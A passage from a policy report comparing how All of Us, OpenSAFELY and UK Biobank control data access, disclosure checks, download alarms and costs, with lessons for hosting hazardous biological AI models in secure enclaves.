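Researchers may not publish participant counts below 20, except zero. This threshold is higher than the ONS's 10 and Genomics England's 5. The All of Us Research Program's wording varies on whether 20 itself is allowed. Its code of conduct forbids figures for "fewer than 20" people, but its *Data and Statistics Dissemination Policy* forbids any count from 1 to 20. *Assessing the Data Quality Dimensions of Partial and Complete Mastectomy Cohorts*, a study of patients in the dataset, follows the stricter version and hides every count of 20 or less.

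The rule also covers counts that a reader could calculate. Suppose a study has 150 patients, of whom 142 took a drug and 8 did not. The All of Us Research Program's *How to comply with the All of Us Data and Statistics Dissemination* allows two ways of reporting such a group, shown in the last two rows.

| Version of the table | Took the drug | Did not | Total | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All counts | 142 | 8 | 150 | No |
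| Small count hidden | 142 | hidden | 150 | No, because 150 − 142 = 8 |
| Upper limits | 142 | ≤20 | ≤162 | Yes |
| Total only | hidden | hidden | 150 | Yes |

Percentages fall under the same rule, since anyone told that 5.3% of the 150 patients did not take the drug can recover the 8.

Researchers with a "compelling reason" to publish a participant count below the programme's minimum can request an exception. They must apply on a form and get the Resource Access Board's approval before they submit the paper, and the programme warns that exceptions will be rare. This seriously limits the study of rare diseases. If only 15 participants have a condition, a paper about them cannot give that number without an exception. Genomics England, by contrast, has a routine way to export a single patient's variant.

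Researchers mostly check for themselves that they follow the rule against publishing small counts. The All of Us Research Program's *All of Us Researcher Publication, Presentation, and Poster Checklist* includes a box they tick to confirm that their paper contains none. They must also notify the programme at least two weeks before a paper appears, which gives staff a chance to look at it, but they are not asking for permission. For tables that researchers download before publication, the programme's *Policy Questions* only "highly recommend" minimum counts of 20.

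### Download alarms

The code of conduct forbids researchers to copy, download or photograph participant-level data. To enforce this, the programme monitors data transfers and raises an "egress alert" when the volume is unusually large. Under the All of Us Research Program's *Egress Alert Policy*, an alert shuts down the researcher's virtual machine. She receives a form with questions about what she was doing, whether any data reached her own computer and what the column headings were. If the volume was very high, the programme also disables her account until the security team has reviewed her answers.

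Ordinary work can also trigger an alert, even though nothing has left the platform. The cause may be a query that returns a very large table, a notebook full of printed results or a long error message. If researchers trigger alerts often, the programme advises them to split their work into smaller stages and clear old output.

An alarm based on volume can also miss someone removing participant data. A list with one diagnosis for each participant takes up far less space than a single genome, and a larger dataset could be taken in small pieces over time. Judging by the questions on the form, some data may already have reached the researcher's computer by the time the machine stops.

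Researchers who need to download a large file of summary statistics can ask for an exemption from the download limit. If the programme agrees, it relaxes the limit for one user in one workspace for 48 hours. The All of Us Research Program's *Large Download Requests* rules out participant-level data in all cases, but leaves the applicant to confirm that the file contains none. These rules were written with statistics in mind. The workbench now offers software for training AI models, yet the alert policy does not mention trained models.

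### The inspector general's audit

The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services tested the controls during an audit that included a site visit in March 2024. HHS OIG's *The National Institutes of Health Needs to Improve the Cybersecurity* (2025) reports that users who tried to download participant-level data saw a warning that this was prohibited, but could still download it by ticking a box to certify that the download would follow the rules. Vanderbilt's team explained that the system could not block prohibited files because it could not tell what type of data a file contained.

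UK Biobank had the same gap, and researchers appear to have used it to export the records that sellers later advertised. For All of Us, the auditors found that such a download was possible but did not examine whether anyone had made one.

The audit found other faults:

- Staff who logged in from abroad without approval got a warning that they had 24 hours to produce it, and could keep working in the meantime.
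- The department's security office wanted systems with genomic data classed as high-risk. NIH knew this but had not told Vanderbilt, which had classed the platform as moderate-risk.
- Vanderbilt's own plans allowed 30 days to fix critical weaknesses, twice as long as its agreement with NIH.

Anyone planning a biological AI enclave can learn the most from the second fault. Vanderbilt had gone beyond the minimum for a moderate-risk system, but it was guarding against the threats it knew of.

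NIH accepted all five of the auditors' recommendations, with a reservation about the one on downloads. It replied that researchers must be able to take out results to publish, and that the programme had considered alternatives and found that its existing approach met its policies "without creating undue barriers to research", but it promised to review the controls. HHS OIG marked the recommendation on downloads as implemented on 17 April 2026. The workbench may still allow the downloads, because the recommendation could be met by a "compensating control" such as better monitoring.

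There is little evidence on how well researchers comply. The programme can revoke a violator's access and publish their name, and every user agrees to this in advance. But neither the alert policy nor the audit gives the number of alerts, false alerts, or accounts the programme has closed. Papers that suppress small counts show that some researchers know the rule, but not whether anyone has kept a private copy of the records.

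### Users, findings and smaller institutions

The workbench has grown quickly. About a year after it opened for testing, more than 200 institutions had signed the agreement, according to The Nation's Health. By August 2023, Bick and colleagues counted 556 institutions, more than 5,000 approved researchers and more than 4,400 projects. Verily (2025), the health technology company that supplies the platform, reported more than 17,000 registered researchers in June 2025. Registered researchers may include many who rarely log in, so the two researcher counts are not strictly comparable.

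Bick and colleagues also tested whether the data are good enough for genetics research. They looked for variants associated with LDL cholesterol in 91,749 participants and found 20 regions of the genome that earlier research had linked to it. Their estimates of the variants' effects agreed closely with those of another large study. Across 245,388 genomes, they identified more than 275 million variants missing from a standard catalogue. Although the programme was assessing its own resource, recovering known results is a reasonable test, and this suggests that the data remain useful for this kind of work after identifiers are removed.

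All of Us has made more effort than most platforms to reach beyond large research universities. It gives new users some free credits towards cloud charges. Its training arm, the All of Us Researcher Academy, has held events for historically Black colleges and universities and started a course for people who want to train others, according to the Academy's *Connections* newsletter (2026). *Building analytical capacity for research at Federally Qualified Health Centers* describes a similar effort at publicly supported clinics. A breakdown of active users by type of institution would be better evidence of success than a list of courses.

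### The new workbench

In January 2026 the programme began moving users to a second version of the workbench, built on a Verily platform. Users had until 30 June to transfer their workspaces, after which the programme shut down the old version and archived whatever remained. Researchers had to start each transfer themselves, which required up-to-date training and a valid billing account.

The new version offers JupyterLab, RStudio, SAS and graphics processors for AI work. Some features were still missing at the deadline, including a tool for extracting genomic data, according to the All of Us Research Program's *What to expect during the Researcher Workbench Migration*. The new version also omits the oldest releases of the dataset, so researchers can't use it to rerun early studies on the original data.

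Cloud work requires its own skills. In the blog *Biobank Intro Series*, sklasfeld (2026), who spent months on both this workbench and UK Biobank's platform, complains that the biggest expense is time spent rerunning failed analyses, rather than computing or storage. The two platforms also have different command-line tools, so experience on one only partly carries over to the other.

The new workbench connects to Git repositories, where researchers store and share code outside the platform. The All of Us Research Program's *Researcher Workbench 2.0 FAQs* tells them to clear all results from their files before sharing code this way, and to check that no participant's data remain in the code or comments. UK Biobank's users had similar obligations, but some accidentally published participants' records on GitHub.

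### Countries of concern and budget cuts

All of Us set out to serve researchers "around the world regardless of country of origin", and by 2024 it had begun to admit users from abroad. On 4 April 2025 NIH barred institutions in what the US government calls countries of concern from its controlled-access data repositories. NIH told the auditors that Vanderbilt also blocks logins to the workbench from those countries. The ban would have excluded the Chinese hospitals in the UK Biobank case, but it does not stop a researcher at an approved institution from downloading a file and passing it on.

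Funding has been less certain since 2025. For a decade, the programme drew on funds that Congress had set aside in the 21st Century Cures Act. The law that funded NIH in fiscal year 2025 cut a combined $280 million from brain research and the precision medicine initiative, which includes All of Us, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In June 2026, a coalition of universities, companies, medical providers and participants' groups asked the congressional committees that set NIH's budget for dedicated money for fiscal year 2027 (*Dedicated FY 2027 funding for the All of Us Research Program*, 2026). The shared research environment that Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund would face the same uncertainty, and its host would still have to guard whatever it held if money ran short.

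## OpenSAFELY, where researchers send code and never browse the records

Researchers using OpenSAFELY write a program, which the platform runs on patients' records where the researchers cannot see them. They get back tables and charts that summarise many patients at once. UK Biobank, Genomics England and All of Us, by contrast, let researchers open and read a participant's record. The University of Oxford and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine developed OpenSAFELY for research on COVID-19, according to *The NHS OpenSAFELY Data Analytics Service*, a page on the website of Clifton Rise Family Practice, a GP surgery. Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science builds and supports the software, and NHS England decides who may use it.

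The platform covers the coded parts of GP records in England, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and test results, and links them to hospital records and death certificates. Two companies, TPP and Optum (formerly EMIS), supply the systems where GPs keep these records. The data stay in those systems, according to NHS England's *Expansion of OpenSAFELY Analytics Platform*, so researchers' code has to run there.

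### From dummy data to a table

Suppose an epidemiologist has approval to study how many patients receive only one prescription for atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. She writes her program on her own computer or in an online workspace on GitHub. She can test it only on dummy data, which are randomly generated records of made-up patients.

In the first part of the program, she specifies the data she needs in ehrQL, a query language the team created for the platform. The dataset can have only one row per patient, so she has to decide in advance how to summarise each patient's history. The Bennett Institute's *How (and why) we work with patient-level data in OpenSAFELY* (2026) gives an example of two patients with five prescriptions between them.

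| Patient | Prescriptions in the GP record, 2025 | First | Last | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 January, 19 June, 22 August | 12 January | 22 August | 3 |
| B | 11 April, 1 December | 11 April | 1 December | 2 |

The epidemiologist needs only the number of prescriptions for each patient, so she leaves the dates out of her dataset. The second part of her program, written in R, Python or Stata, counts the patients with a single prescription in each age band. She submits the program, and the platform runs both parts on the real records.

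| Place | What she can see | What stays hidden from her |
|---|---|---|
| Her own computer | Her code and the dummy data | All real data |
| The record supplier's system | Whether her program ran | The full records and the one-row-per-patient dataset |
| The results server | Her summary tables and error logs | Files that she or the platform has marked as patient-level |
| Outside the platform | Tables that have passed the output check | Everything else |

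Software checks each file before it appears on the results server. It holds back files that are too large or of the wrong type, and any table with a column of patient identifiers. OpenSAFELY's *Platform news* says the team added these checks to catch mistakes. A researcher who deliberately deleted the identifier column could probably get some patient-level data onto the results server and read them there. She would still have to get the data past the output check to take them out.

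She would also leave evidence, because OpenSAFELY keeps a public log of every job researchers ask it to run, with links to the version of the code that ran and the changes since the previous run. Account sharing, which UK Biobank failed to prevent, would expose less in OpenSAFELY because someone using a borrowed account would normally find only summaries on the results server.

### What may leave

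OpenSAFELY's *Applying statistical disclosure control* requires researchers to hide every count of 7 or fewer and then round the remaining counts to the nearest 5. Zeros can usually stay.

| Age | Actual count | Released count |
|---|---|---|
| 21–30 | 3 | Hidden |
| 31–40 | 8 | 10 |
| 41–50 | 16 | 15 |
| 51 and over | 23 | 25 |
| Total | 50 | 50 |

The released total is the sum of the rounded counts, so a reader cannot work out the hidden count by subtraction. It equals the true total here only by coincidence.

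The threshold used to be 5, but a count of 6 or 7 rounded to 5 and an 8 rounded to 10, so anyone who saw a 5 knew the true figure was 6 or 7. Now the smallest count that researchers normally release is 10, which could stand for anything from 8 to 12. For survival curves, where the difference between no deaths and a few deaths matters, the documentation suggests another method that turns counts from 1 to 6 into 3 and counts from 7 to 12 into 9. OpenSAFELY's *Updated output checking processes* reports that rounding has made little difference to how researchers interpret most results, because the platform covers so many patients.

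Differencing is also a risk when a researcher revises her own study. According to the documentation, if the epidemiologist adds one diagnosis code to her definition, she may have to wait to rerun the study until enough patients have moved between practices.

OpenSAFELY's *Permitted Outputs Policy* also forbids results that could identify a doctor, a GP practice or any area as small as a local authority. OpenSAFELY's *Requesting release of research outputs* limits tables to 5,000 rows and files to 16 megabytes.

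### The checkers and their workload

Two trained checkers independently review each file and approve it, ask for changes or reject it. The checkers are researchers who use the platform themselves. They take a course from Felix Ritchie's group at the University of the West of England, then must pass an assessment with sample requests and an essay question. Bennett Institute's *The Opensafely Output Checking Service* (2023) reports a core team of a dozen people, although more than 40 researchers had attended the course.

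OpenSAFELY has published more about its output checking than the other three platforms have about theirs. Researchers made 447 requests for checks between July 2021 and October 2022, according to the Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023). Checkers answered 49% of them within two days and 91% within seven. These figures measure the time to a reply, so a researcher who had to correct a table waited longer for its release. In a sample of 75 requests, about 95% took a reviewer less than half an hour.

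By late 2022, researchers were sending about 40 requests a month to have results released. Even if two checkers each spent half an hour on every request, checking would take only 40 hours a month. UK Biobank expected to need more than 80 full-time staff for manual checks. It has far more users, but OpenSAFELY's design also keeps requests down. Researchers can study their summaries on the results server without asking for a release, and the team expects them to request mainly final results. The Bennett Institute analysed 84 projects and found a median of two requests per project.

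The current target for a reply is five working days. OpenSAFELY's *Review process for release requests* attributes about 30% of rejections to unrounded counts, 20% to small counts that researchers should have hidden, and 25% to poor explanations of what a file contains. It does not give the overall rejection rate, so these percentages cannot show how often the check stops a disclosure.

### The pandemic studies

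According to Oxford's Nuffield Department of Primary Care Health Sciences, researchers used OpenSAFELY during the pandemic to analyse the records of 17 million people, and the results informed policy on shielding (the advice to the most vulnerable to stay at home). The researchers found that older people, men and people in deprived areas were among those more likely to die of COVID-19. NHS England says the platform also provided evidence on how well vaccines worked and how patients' care changed during and after the pandemic.

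By December 2024, analysts from 32 organisations were running 181 projects and had published 86 peer-reviewed papers, according to the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY booklet 2024* (2024). A year later, *NHS OpenSAFELY* (2025) reported 200 approved projects and more than 90 papers. That is a little under one paper for every two projects, though some projects produced reports for the health service instead.

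Output had clearly slowed by then. The minutes of the oversight group's January meeting record four papers and two preprints since October and link the lower demand to the restriction to COVID-19 research (OpenSAFELY, 2026). Fewer people had COVID-19 questions, so the slowdown is poor evidence about the design.

### Opening to other diseases

In *NHS expands use of secure COVID-19 research platform* (2023), NHS England announced that researchers would be able to study diseases other than COVID-19, and promised to take new applicants as soon as possible in 2024. The whole service closed temporarily in July 2024.

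One reason was that OpenSAFELY now had to respect opt-outs, which let patients stop their GP from sharing their records for purposes beyond their own care. A patient could move from a practice that used TPP to one that used EMIS and opt out there without TPP learning of it. NHS England also had to finish new data agreements with both suppliers. The TPP half reopened on 7 August, after the team had excluded everyone who had left a TPP practice for a reason other than death.

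This protected the patients but distorted the data. Suppose 1,000 people were on a practice's list in 2015, and since then 100 have died while registered and 400 have moved away. The true share who died while registered is 10%. Without the 400 who left, the share appears to be 100 out of 600, or about 17%. The team published a warning about the problem, which researchers might otherwise have missed because they could not see who was missing. Researchers could at least rerun the same code once the team found a better solution.

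The EMIS half stayed closed much longer. In January 2026, the oversight group heard that Optum's initial contract had been signed, a first step toward restarting it.

In July 2025 the health secretary gave NHS England legal authority to run a pilot covering other diseases until 31 March 2027. In *Expansion of the OpenSAFELY secure COVID-19 research platform* (2025), NHS England asked every GP practice to instruct its supplier to make the data available, and by January more than 80% had agreed. In *OpenSAFELY news* (2026), the Bennett Institute invited applications from 23 February to 30 April, at a charge of £25,000 per project. The institute would check that each application was complete and feasible, and NHS England would then decide whether to approve it.

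NHS England promised decisions on the applications by 31 May. But it asked its advisory group of GPs about four of them only on 8 and 15 June, according to the minutes in NHS England's *Profession Advisory Group (PAG)* (2026). The group supported all four on 23 June and found a fifth application incomplete. By then, more than two and a half years had passed since the announcement. Most of the known causes of the delay were legal and contractual, so a host that copied OpenSAFELY's software for pathogen data might still face them.

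The rules were also still developing as applications came in. GSK, which makes the shingles vaccine, co-sponsored one of the four studies, on whether the vaccine reduces dementia. The GPs supported the study before they had agreed on general principles for commercial applications. A week later they asked for more detail about a study that would include dashboards for GP practices. They thought figures for individual practices could be allowed with special care, although the published policy on outputs forbids results that identify a practice.

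### Working without seeing the records

New users have to learn ehrQL, and the technical documentation for the whole platform is 150,000 words long. Researchers can use dummy data to find out that a program crashes, but not that GPs rarely use a particular code or record it in an unexpected way.

The GP advisers gave an example when reviewing a study of inclisiran, a cholesterol-lowering injection. There is no code for giving this injection. Some practices record a general injection code and type the drug's name beside it as free text, which the platform does not include. A researcher who could browse records might notice unexplained injections in patients with an inclisiran prescription. On OpenSAFELY, she has to suspect the problem before she can write a query to look for it. An online tool helps a little by showing how often practices across the country use each code.

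Programs that work on the dummy data can also fail on the real data. The researcher can read the error log on the results server, but she can take a copy out only in exceptional circumstances, after deleting everything unnecessary. She may not describe an unreleased result to anyone or let a colleague look over her shoulder. If only one person on a team has access to the results server, the team therefore can't discuss her results until they are released.

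Some failures occurred simply because researchers had tested their code with different software versions from those on the platform. In 2023 the team released a command that runs the platform's versions on a user's computer, and in 2024 it added the online workspaces.

OpenSAFELY helps beginners mainly through co-piloting, in which an experienced user from the Bennett Institute supports each new project for its first six weeks, aiming to produce initial results in that time. The institute reports consistently positive feedback. In a separate article, Bennett Institute (2025) acknowledges that users have "a few hoops to jump through" but argues that these keep results safe and help people write code that can handle national datasets. Both accounts come from the team itself, and neither compares how long a study takes on OpenSAFELY and on an ordinary TRE.

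OpenSAFELY depends on one institute, which writes the software, screens applications and supplies the co-pilots and the core team of output checkers. Its service contract with NHS England was due to expire in November 2026, and in January they were hurrying to renew it. The institute also has long-term grants from Wellcome and was hiring six more people. Because its code is free to reuse, other organisations could run their own versions. Pilots have begun at a US data centre, with the Global Burden of Disease project, and with data from ten English schools.

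### Methods that fit and methods that do not

OpenSAFELY works best when researchers can define their question in advance and it concerns events that GPs code reliably in large numbers of patients. For example, they can compare death rates between groups, follow prescribing over time or estimate how well a vaccine works. OpenSAFELY suits regular reports particularly well, because the same code can run again on newer data.

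Exploratory work is possible but slow. A researcher can change her program and look at new summaries as often as she likes, but she cannot scan individual histories for patterns she had not thought to look for. She also cannot bring in her own data, even for a separate part of the analysis.

OpenSAFELY's *Permitted Methods Policy* is much stricter about AI than Genomics England, which lets researchers train a model as long as it stays inside the environment. Unless researchers first get written permission, the policy bars neural networks, large language models and even simpler methods such as random forests and clustering, whether or not they plan to export anything. When OpenSAFELY introduced the policy in 2024, it said that it could not pay for the extra computing, and that nobody had worked out how to check the outputs of some of these methods for private data. Smith similarly argues in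 *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* that trained models carry a different type of disclosure risk from ordinary statistics.

In June 2026 the GP advisers questioned whether the machine learning in one of the new applications, a University of Bristol project, was compatible with the policy, and postponed the discussion to July, according to NHS England's minutes.

Even with permission, the platform would not be suitable for training large models. Such a model might learn from the order and timing of thousands of events, but a dataset with one row per patient mostly removes that information. The limit on file size would also be a problem, since a model with 10 million weights at two bytes each takes up 20 megabytes, and many biological AI models are far larger. Running approved queries on a finished model that users cannot see would be a different task from training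 one.

medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) argues that researchers should test models inside a secure environment and take out only the knowledge they gain, such as which patients benefit from a drug. The group has a representative on OpenSAFELY's oversight group, and its article is about another NHS environment. Its argument works well when the finding fits in a sentence or a table. It works less well when the useful result is the model itself, which is also the drawback of Genomics England's ban on exporting models.

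## What the platforms cost and who pays

OpenSAFELY charges £25,000 for a project, while UK Biobank charges students £500 for three years' use of its data, though the two prices cover different things. A TRE's host has to pay for access to the data, computing, storage, and the staff who vet applicants and check outputs. Each host passes some of these costs on to researchers and relies on other funders for the rest.

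| Platform | Access | Computing | Storage | Vetting and checking | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | Project pays £3,000 to £9,000 for three years | Project pays from 1.7p an hour | AWS sponsors UK Biobank's files; project pays 1.8p per gigabyte a month for its own | Fees cover the handling of applications; UK Biobank is buying the output check | UK Biobank, June 2026 |
| Genomics England | Companies arrange terms individually | Genomics England | Genomics England | Genomics England | Genomics England |
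| All of Us | NIH, which funds the programme | Researcher, after free credits | Researcher, after free credits | NIH, though researchers check most results themselves | All of Us Research Program, 2026 |
| OpenSAFELY | Project pays £25,000 | OpenSAFELY | Records stay with the GP system suppliers | NHS England and Wellcome fund the Bennett Institute | Bennett Institute, 2026 |

OpenSAFELY's charge is high partly because each project needs a lot of staff time, including six weeks of support from an experienced user. The charge probably still covers only a small part of the service's costs. The four projects that the GP advisers supported in June 2026 would bring in £100,000 in total, a small sum for an institute that was hiring six more people.

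Genomics England provides academics with infrastructure and computing but no grants, so they have to find their salaries elsewhere. It will write letters of support for their grant applications. Companies join by contacting the partnerships directors, according to Genomics England's *Introduction to the Research Network*, and presumably negotiate a price with them.

### UK Biobank's access fees

UK Biobank publishes the most detailed prices of the four. The fees below exclude VAT.

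| Tier | Data | First three years | Each further year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Questionnaires, physical measurements, health records | £3,000 | £1,000 |
| 2 | Tier 1 plus blood tests, protein measurements and genotypes | £6,000 | £2,000 |
| 3 | Tier 2 plus scans and whole genomes | £9,000 | £3,000 |
| Reduced fee for students and lower-income countries | All tiers | £500 | £175 |

For now, projects can use scans at the tier 2 price and protein measurements at the tier 1 price. Each additional institution costs £1,000 in total for the first three years and £500 a year after that. Two universities studying whole genomes together for five years would pay £17,000, including £2,000 for the second university.

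Until 2021, each project paid UK Biobank a one-off fee of £1,750 for the core data and £500 for the largest files. According to UK Biobank's *Transitional Arrangements and FAQs*, the data had grown since 2012, and the one-off fee had not covered the cost of updates and extensions. UK Biobank sets its fees to recover only the extra cost of serving each application. According to its *Costs & financial support*, the fees do not contribute to the hundreds of millions of pounds spent on building and managing the collection.

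In July 2026 UK Biobank, which had stopped taking applications after the closure, was aiming to accept them again late in the year.

### How the cloud bill adds up

The access fee doesn't cover analysis. Wellcome's funding makes entry to the platform free, but users pay its operator, DNAnexus, for computing, storage and taking out results, according to UK Biobank's *How much will it cost me to use the UKB-RAP?*

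A researcher chooses a virtual machine and pays for the time it runs, even when it is idle. In mid-2026 a basic machine with two processors cost 6.3p an hour, and the largest of the newer machines, with eight graphics processors (GPUs), cost £11.29 an hour. If she forgets to switch a machine off over a 60-hour weekend, she pays £3.77 for the basic one or £677 for the GPU one.

She can pay less by using a "spot" machine, which runs on capacity that nobody else is renting. The basic machine then costs 1.7p an hour. But AWS can take a spot machine back at short notice, and an interrupted job may have to start again. UK Biobank recommends spot machines for most work, but the discount on GPU machines is never more than about a sixth, and there is no discount on the eight-GPU machine above.

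A project pays to store every file it uploads or creates, even when nothing is running. AWS sponsors the storage of UK Biobank's own files, according to DNAnexus' *Costs and Billing*. At the rate researchers pay, storing UK Biobank's 30 petabytes would cost about £535,000 a month, although AWS's actual costs are probably much lower. Transferring files onto the platform is free, and transferring them out costs 5p per gigabyte.

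Researchers cannot tell how much of their bill is DNAnexus' margin, because UK Biobank's calculator gives one rate for each machine and does not show what DNAnexus pays AWS. UK Biobank also pays DNAnexus directly. A two-year contract extension is worth £6.2 million, with £4.8 million for running the service and £1.4 million for development, according to UK Biobank's *Extension of agreement for the management of an informatics platform* (2026).

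UK Biobank did not invite competing bids for the extension. It argued that only DNAnexus could run the existing platform, because the company and its licensors own the software and UK Biobank's licence ends with the contract. A customer in that position has little power to negotiate. UK Biobank plans to invite bids for a new platform in 2027. An organisation hosting biological AI models could avoid this dependence on one supplier by securing the right to keep using the software under another operator.

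### A batch of brain scans

Suppose a laboratory wants to measure the thickness of the cortex in 10,000 brain scans. Processing each scan takes eight hours on a machine with two processors and 16 gigabytes of memory, and produces one gigabyte of files, which the laboratory keeps for a year. These quantities are illustrative, but the prices come from UK Biobank's calculator.

| Item | Spot machines | On-demand machines |
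|---|---|---|
| 80,000 hours of computing | £1,344 | £7,376 |
| Storing 10,000 gigabytes for 12 months | £2,140 | £2,140 |
| Exporting 10 gigabytes of summary results | £0.50 | £0.50 |
| Total | £3,484 | £9,516 |

DNAnexus' *Managing usage and storage costs* advises users to consider deleting intermediate files that they could cheaply re-create. Here, one scan's files cost 1.8p a month to keep and about 13p to make again on spot machines, so deleting them saves money if the laboratory won't need them for eight months.

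The same job has no standard price on a university cluster. Suppose a cluster costs £2 million, lasts five years and can run 4,000 of these jobs at once. If it is never idle, the hardware costs about 1.1p per job per hour. If it is idle half the time, that figure doubles. The university also pays for electricity, storage and staff, and may charge the laboratory for all, some or none of the total. The next table compares the cloud bill with two possible local charges, assuming that local storage is free.

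| Local charge for each hour of a job | Local bill | Cloud bill with spot machines | Cloud bill with on-demand machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1p | £800 | 4.4 times as much | 11.9 times as much |
| 5p | £4,000 | 0.9 times as much | 2.4 times as much |

The Transmitter reported the imaging researchers' claim that the platform cost up to ten times more. That claim is therefore believable for a laboratory that pays a nominal local charge and uses on-demand machines. If the university charges nothing, the ratio is undefined. Most of the difference comes from costs that the university has already paid, rather than from the work using ten times the resources.

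The choice of machine affects the cost almost as much as the local subsidy does. A laboratory that can tolerate interruptions reduces its cloud bill by nearly two-thirds, but this saving isn't available to one that needs GPUs. Repeated runs also widen the gap in pounds between cloud and local bills, since two further on-demand runs would raise the cloud bill to about £24,300 but the cheaper local bill to only £2,400.

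UK Biobank's discounts offset part of the difference. A project that downloads scans has to pay the tier 3 fee, while one that analyses them on the platform currently pays the tier 2 fee, which is £3,000 less. Together with the £1,000 computing credit that UK Biobank offered new projects until summer 2026, that saving would cover the whole spot bill, or about 40% of the on-demand bill. But these are 2026 prices, and the imaging researchers wrote their letter in 2024.

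Actual bills vary even more than the example. Dylan Williams of University College London told UK Biobank that his whole analysis of a gene variant and Alzheimer's disease cost under £5. Brian Browning's project processed the whole-genome data for the entire cohort, using spot machines where possible, and cost about £14,000, or roughly 3p per participant. UK Biobank chose both examples to promote its calculator.

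UK Biobank says that about 90% of projects on the platform cost less than £1,000. This is consistent with the complaint from imaging researchers, whose projects may mostly be in the other 10%. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the projects under £1,000 did their heaviest computing on downloaded copies of the data or had barely begun. It also excludes anyone who looked at the likely cost and never applied.

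### Who is priced out and who gains

Students and researchers in poorer countries can get most of their costs covered. UK Biobank's *Financial support and credit programmes* lists several kinds of help:

| Help | Who qualifies | Who funds it |
|---|---|---|
| Access fee of £500 | Students, for their own project only | UK Biobank |
| Full cost of an application | Researchers in eligible low- and middle-income countries | Five drug companies |
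| £1,000 of computing credit, with more available | Early-career researchers and those in lower-income countries | AWS |
| £1,000 of computing credit per project, with more available | Researchers who qualify for no other help | Wellcome |

All users also get £40 of credit when they join. A postdoctoral researcher who wants to start her own project may qualify for computing credits but, unlike a student, has to pay the full access fee, which could be several times her computing bill.

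The fund for poorer countries began in 2024. Scientists in low- and middle-income countries had carried out only about 50 projects in 12 years, according to Research Professional News' *Donor-funded scheme aims to redress geographic imbalance*. That count presumably excludes China, since Sun Yat-Sen University alone accounts for 39 applications. Even the reduced fee of £500 can exceed a month's average salary in some countries, according to Devex's *'World’s most comprehensive' health database opens to LMIC researchers*.

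The fund had between $70,000 and $90,000 at the time. That would pay the £500 fee for roughly 110 to 140 projects, which is consistent with UK Biobank's hope of tripling the number. But the number may also have been low for other reasons, such as a shortage of salaries, training or reliable internet connections. How many projects have started since 2024, and how many of them reached publication, would show whether removing the fee was enough.

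A cloud platform most helps researchers who don't have their own cluster, but it leaves those with cheap local computing worse off if they have to move to it. Genomics England avoids much of this disparity by providing the computing itself, although it then has to decide how much each project may reasonably use.

### Hosting a biological model

Storage is a large expense for health platforms but would cost very little for a hosted model. A model with 40 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 80 gigabytes, which would cost £1.43 a month to store at UK Biobank's rate. Running the model is much more expensive. If it needs eight GPUs and must always be available, the machine would cost about £99,000 a year at UK Biobank's prices, even if nobody used it on most days. The host could switch the machine off between requests, but users would then have to wait for it to start.

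Retraining costs even more. A 30-day run on 256 GPUs would cost about £260,000 at these prices, and a failed run could cost as much as a successful one. UK Biobank's exemptions let work move elsewhere, but the host of a hazardous model could not allow that, so it would have to buy or rent enough GPUs or refuse the work.

Fixed costs are a further difficulty because a hazardous model would have few users to share them. UK Biobank pays DNAnexus £2.4 million a year to run its platform, which works out at about £145 for each of the roughly 16,500 researchers who used it in 2025. Jassi Pannu guesses that a few dozen laboratories would be affected. If 40 laboratories split the same bill, each would pay £60,000.

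A smaller platform can cost less. Genomics England paid the company Lifebit £525,000 for a year's licence and support for its research software, CloudOS, according to Genomics England's *CloudOS License & Support optional extension* (2025). Split among the 40 laboratories, that would still be about £13,000 each, before computing and staff.

The planned replacement for Genomics England's platform is more expensive. Genomics England (2025) valued the contract at £14.4 million, with cloud infrastructure bought separately. According to Find a Tender, the UK government's procurement site, the supplier would have to serve at least 600 active users a month, rising to 2,000 by the end of a possible five-year term. Over five years, that is £1,440 a year for each of 2,000 users. This figure isn't directly comparable with UK Biobank's £145 because it includes some of the cost of developing the platform,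 but it suggests that a platform's cost does not fall in proportion to its number of users.

The same applies to checking outputs. UK Biobank expects to pay about £2 million for software to assess them (*"Airlock" Output Checking System OCS Decision Engine Development Partner*, 2026). A small enclave might manage without such software, but it would have to keep specialists available even in months with few export requests.

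Charging users the full cost would discourage the people an enclave is meant to attract. A laboratory that faces a large bill for the controlled model may choose a less capable open one, or retrain an open model on its own computers, where nobody oversees the work. Funders therefore have a good reason to subsidise access to the enclave.

Carter and Butchello recommend that funders offer free or low-cost computing to developers who host their models under appropriate managed access procedures. They also want funders to pay for new shared platforms where none exist, and for standard licences and tools for checking users. The experts they interviewed expected a platform to be expensive to set up and maintain. Those from smaller organisations mentioned cloud hosting and legal fees, while staff at US national laboratories were confident that they already had the computers, lawyers and procedures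 they needed.

Free computing would not solve all of this, because someone has to keep verifying users after the grant that built the model ends. Carter and Butchello note that this is difficult for institutions with few resources or high staff turnover. A shared platform would let many developers use the same vetting staff, so subsidizing one is probably better than giving each laboratory its own computing credits.

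Carter and Butchello also describe a cheaper option, in which a developer publishes the code and training data but withholds the weights. This limits access if most people can't afford to train the model. It would protect a hazardous model poorly, because a wealthy attacker could afford the training while an honest laboratory with little money could not. The protection would also weaken as computing became cheaper.

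In October 2026 the UK government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit with £100 million of public funding, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. OpenAI is to provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. The lab's first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster, rather than to host hazardous models for outside researchers. If it did host them, the public money would probably have to cover vetting and security staff, since model credits cannot pay salaries.

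## Accreditation and common standards

Anyone who pays for a biological AI enclave, or puts a model in one, will want evidence that it is secure. Some health platforms provide this through accreditation, in which an outside body checks an applicant against published criteria before allowing it to hold or use data. In the UK, the applicant may be a research environment, a researcher or a project.

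### The Digital Economy Act

The Digital Economy Act 2017 gives British public bodies a legal route to share records with researchers. According to the UK Statistics Authority's *Digital Economy Act Accredited Processing Environments*, an accredited "processor" de-identifies the records. Accredited researchers then work on the de-identified records in a secure environment, and the processor applies disclosure control to anything the researchers keep or publish.

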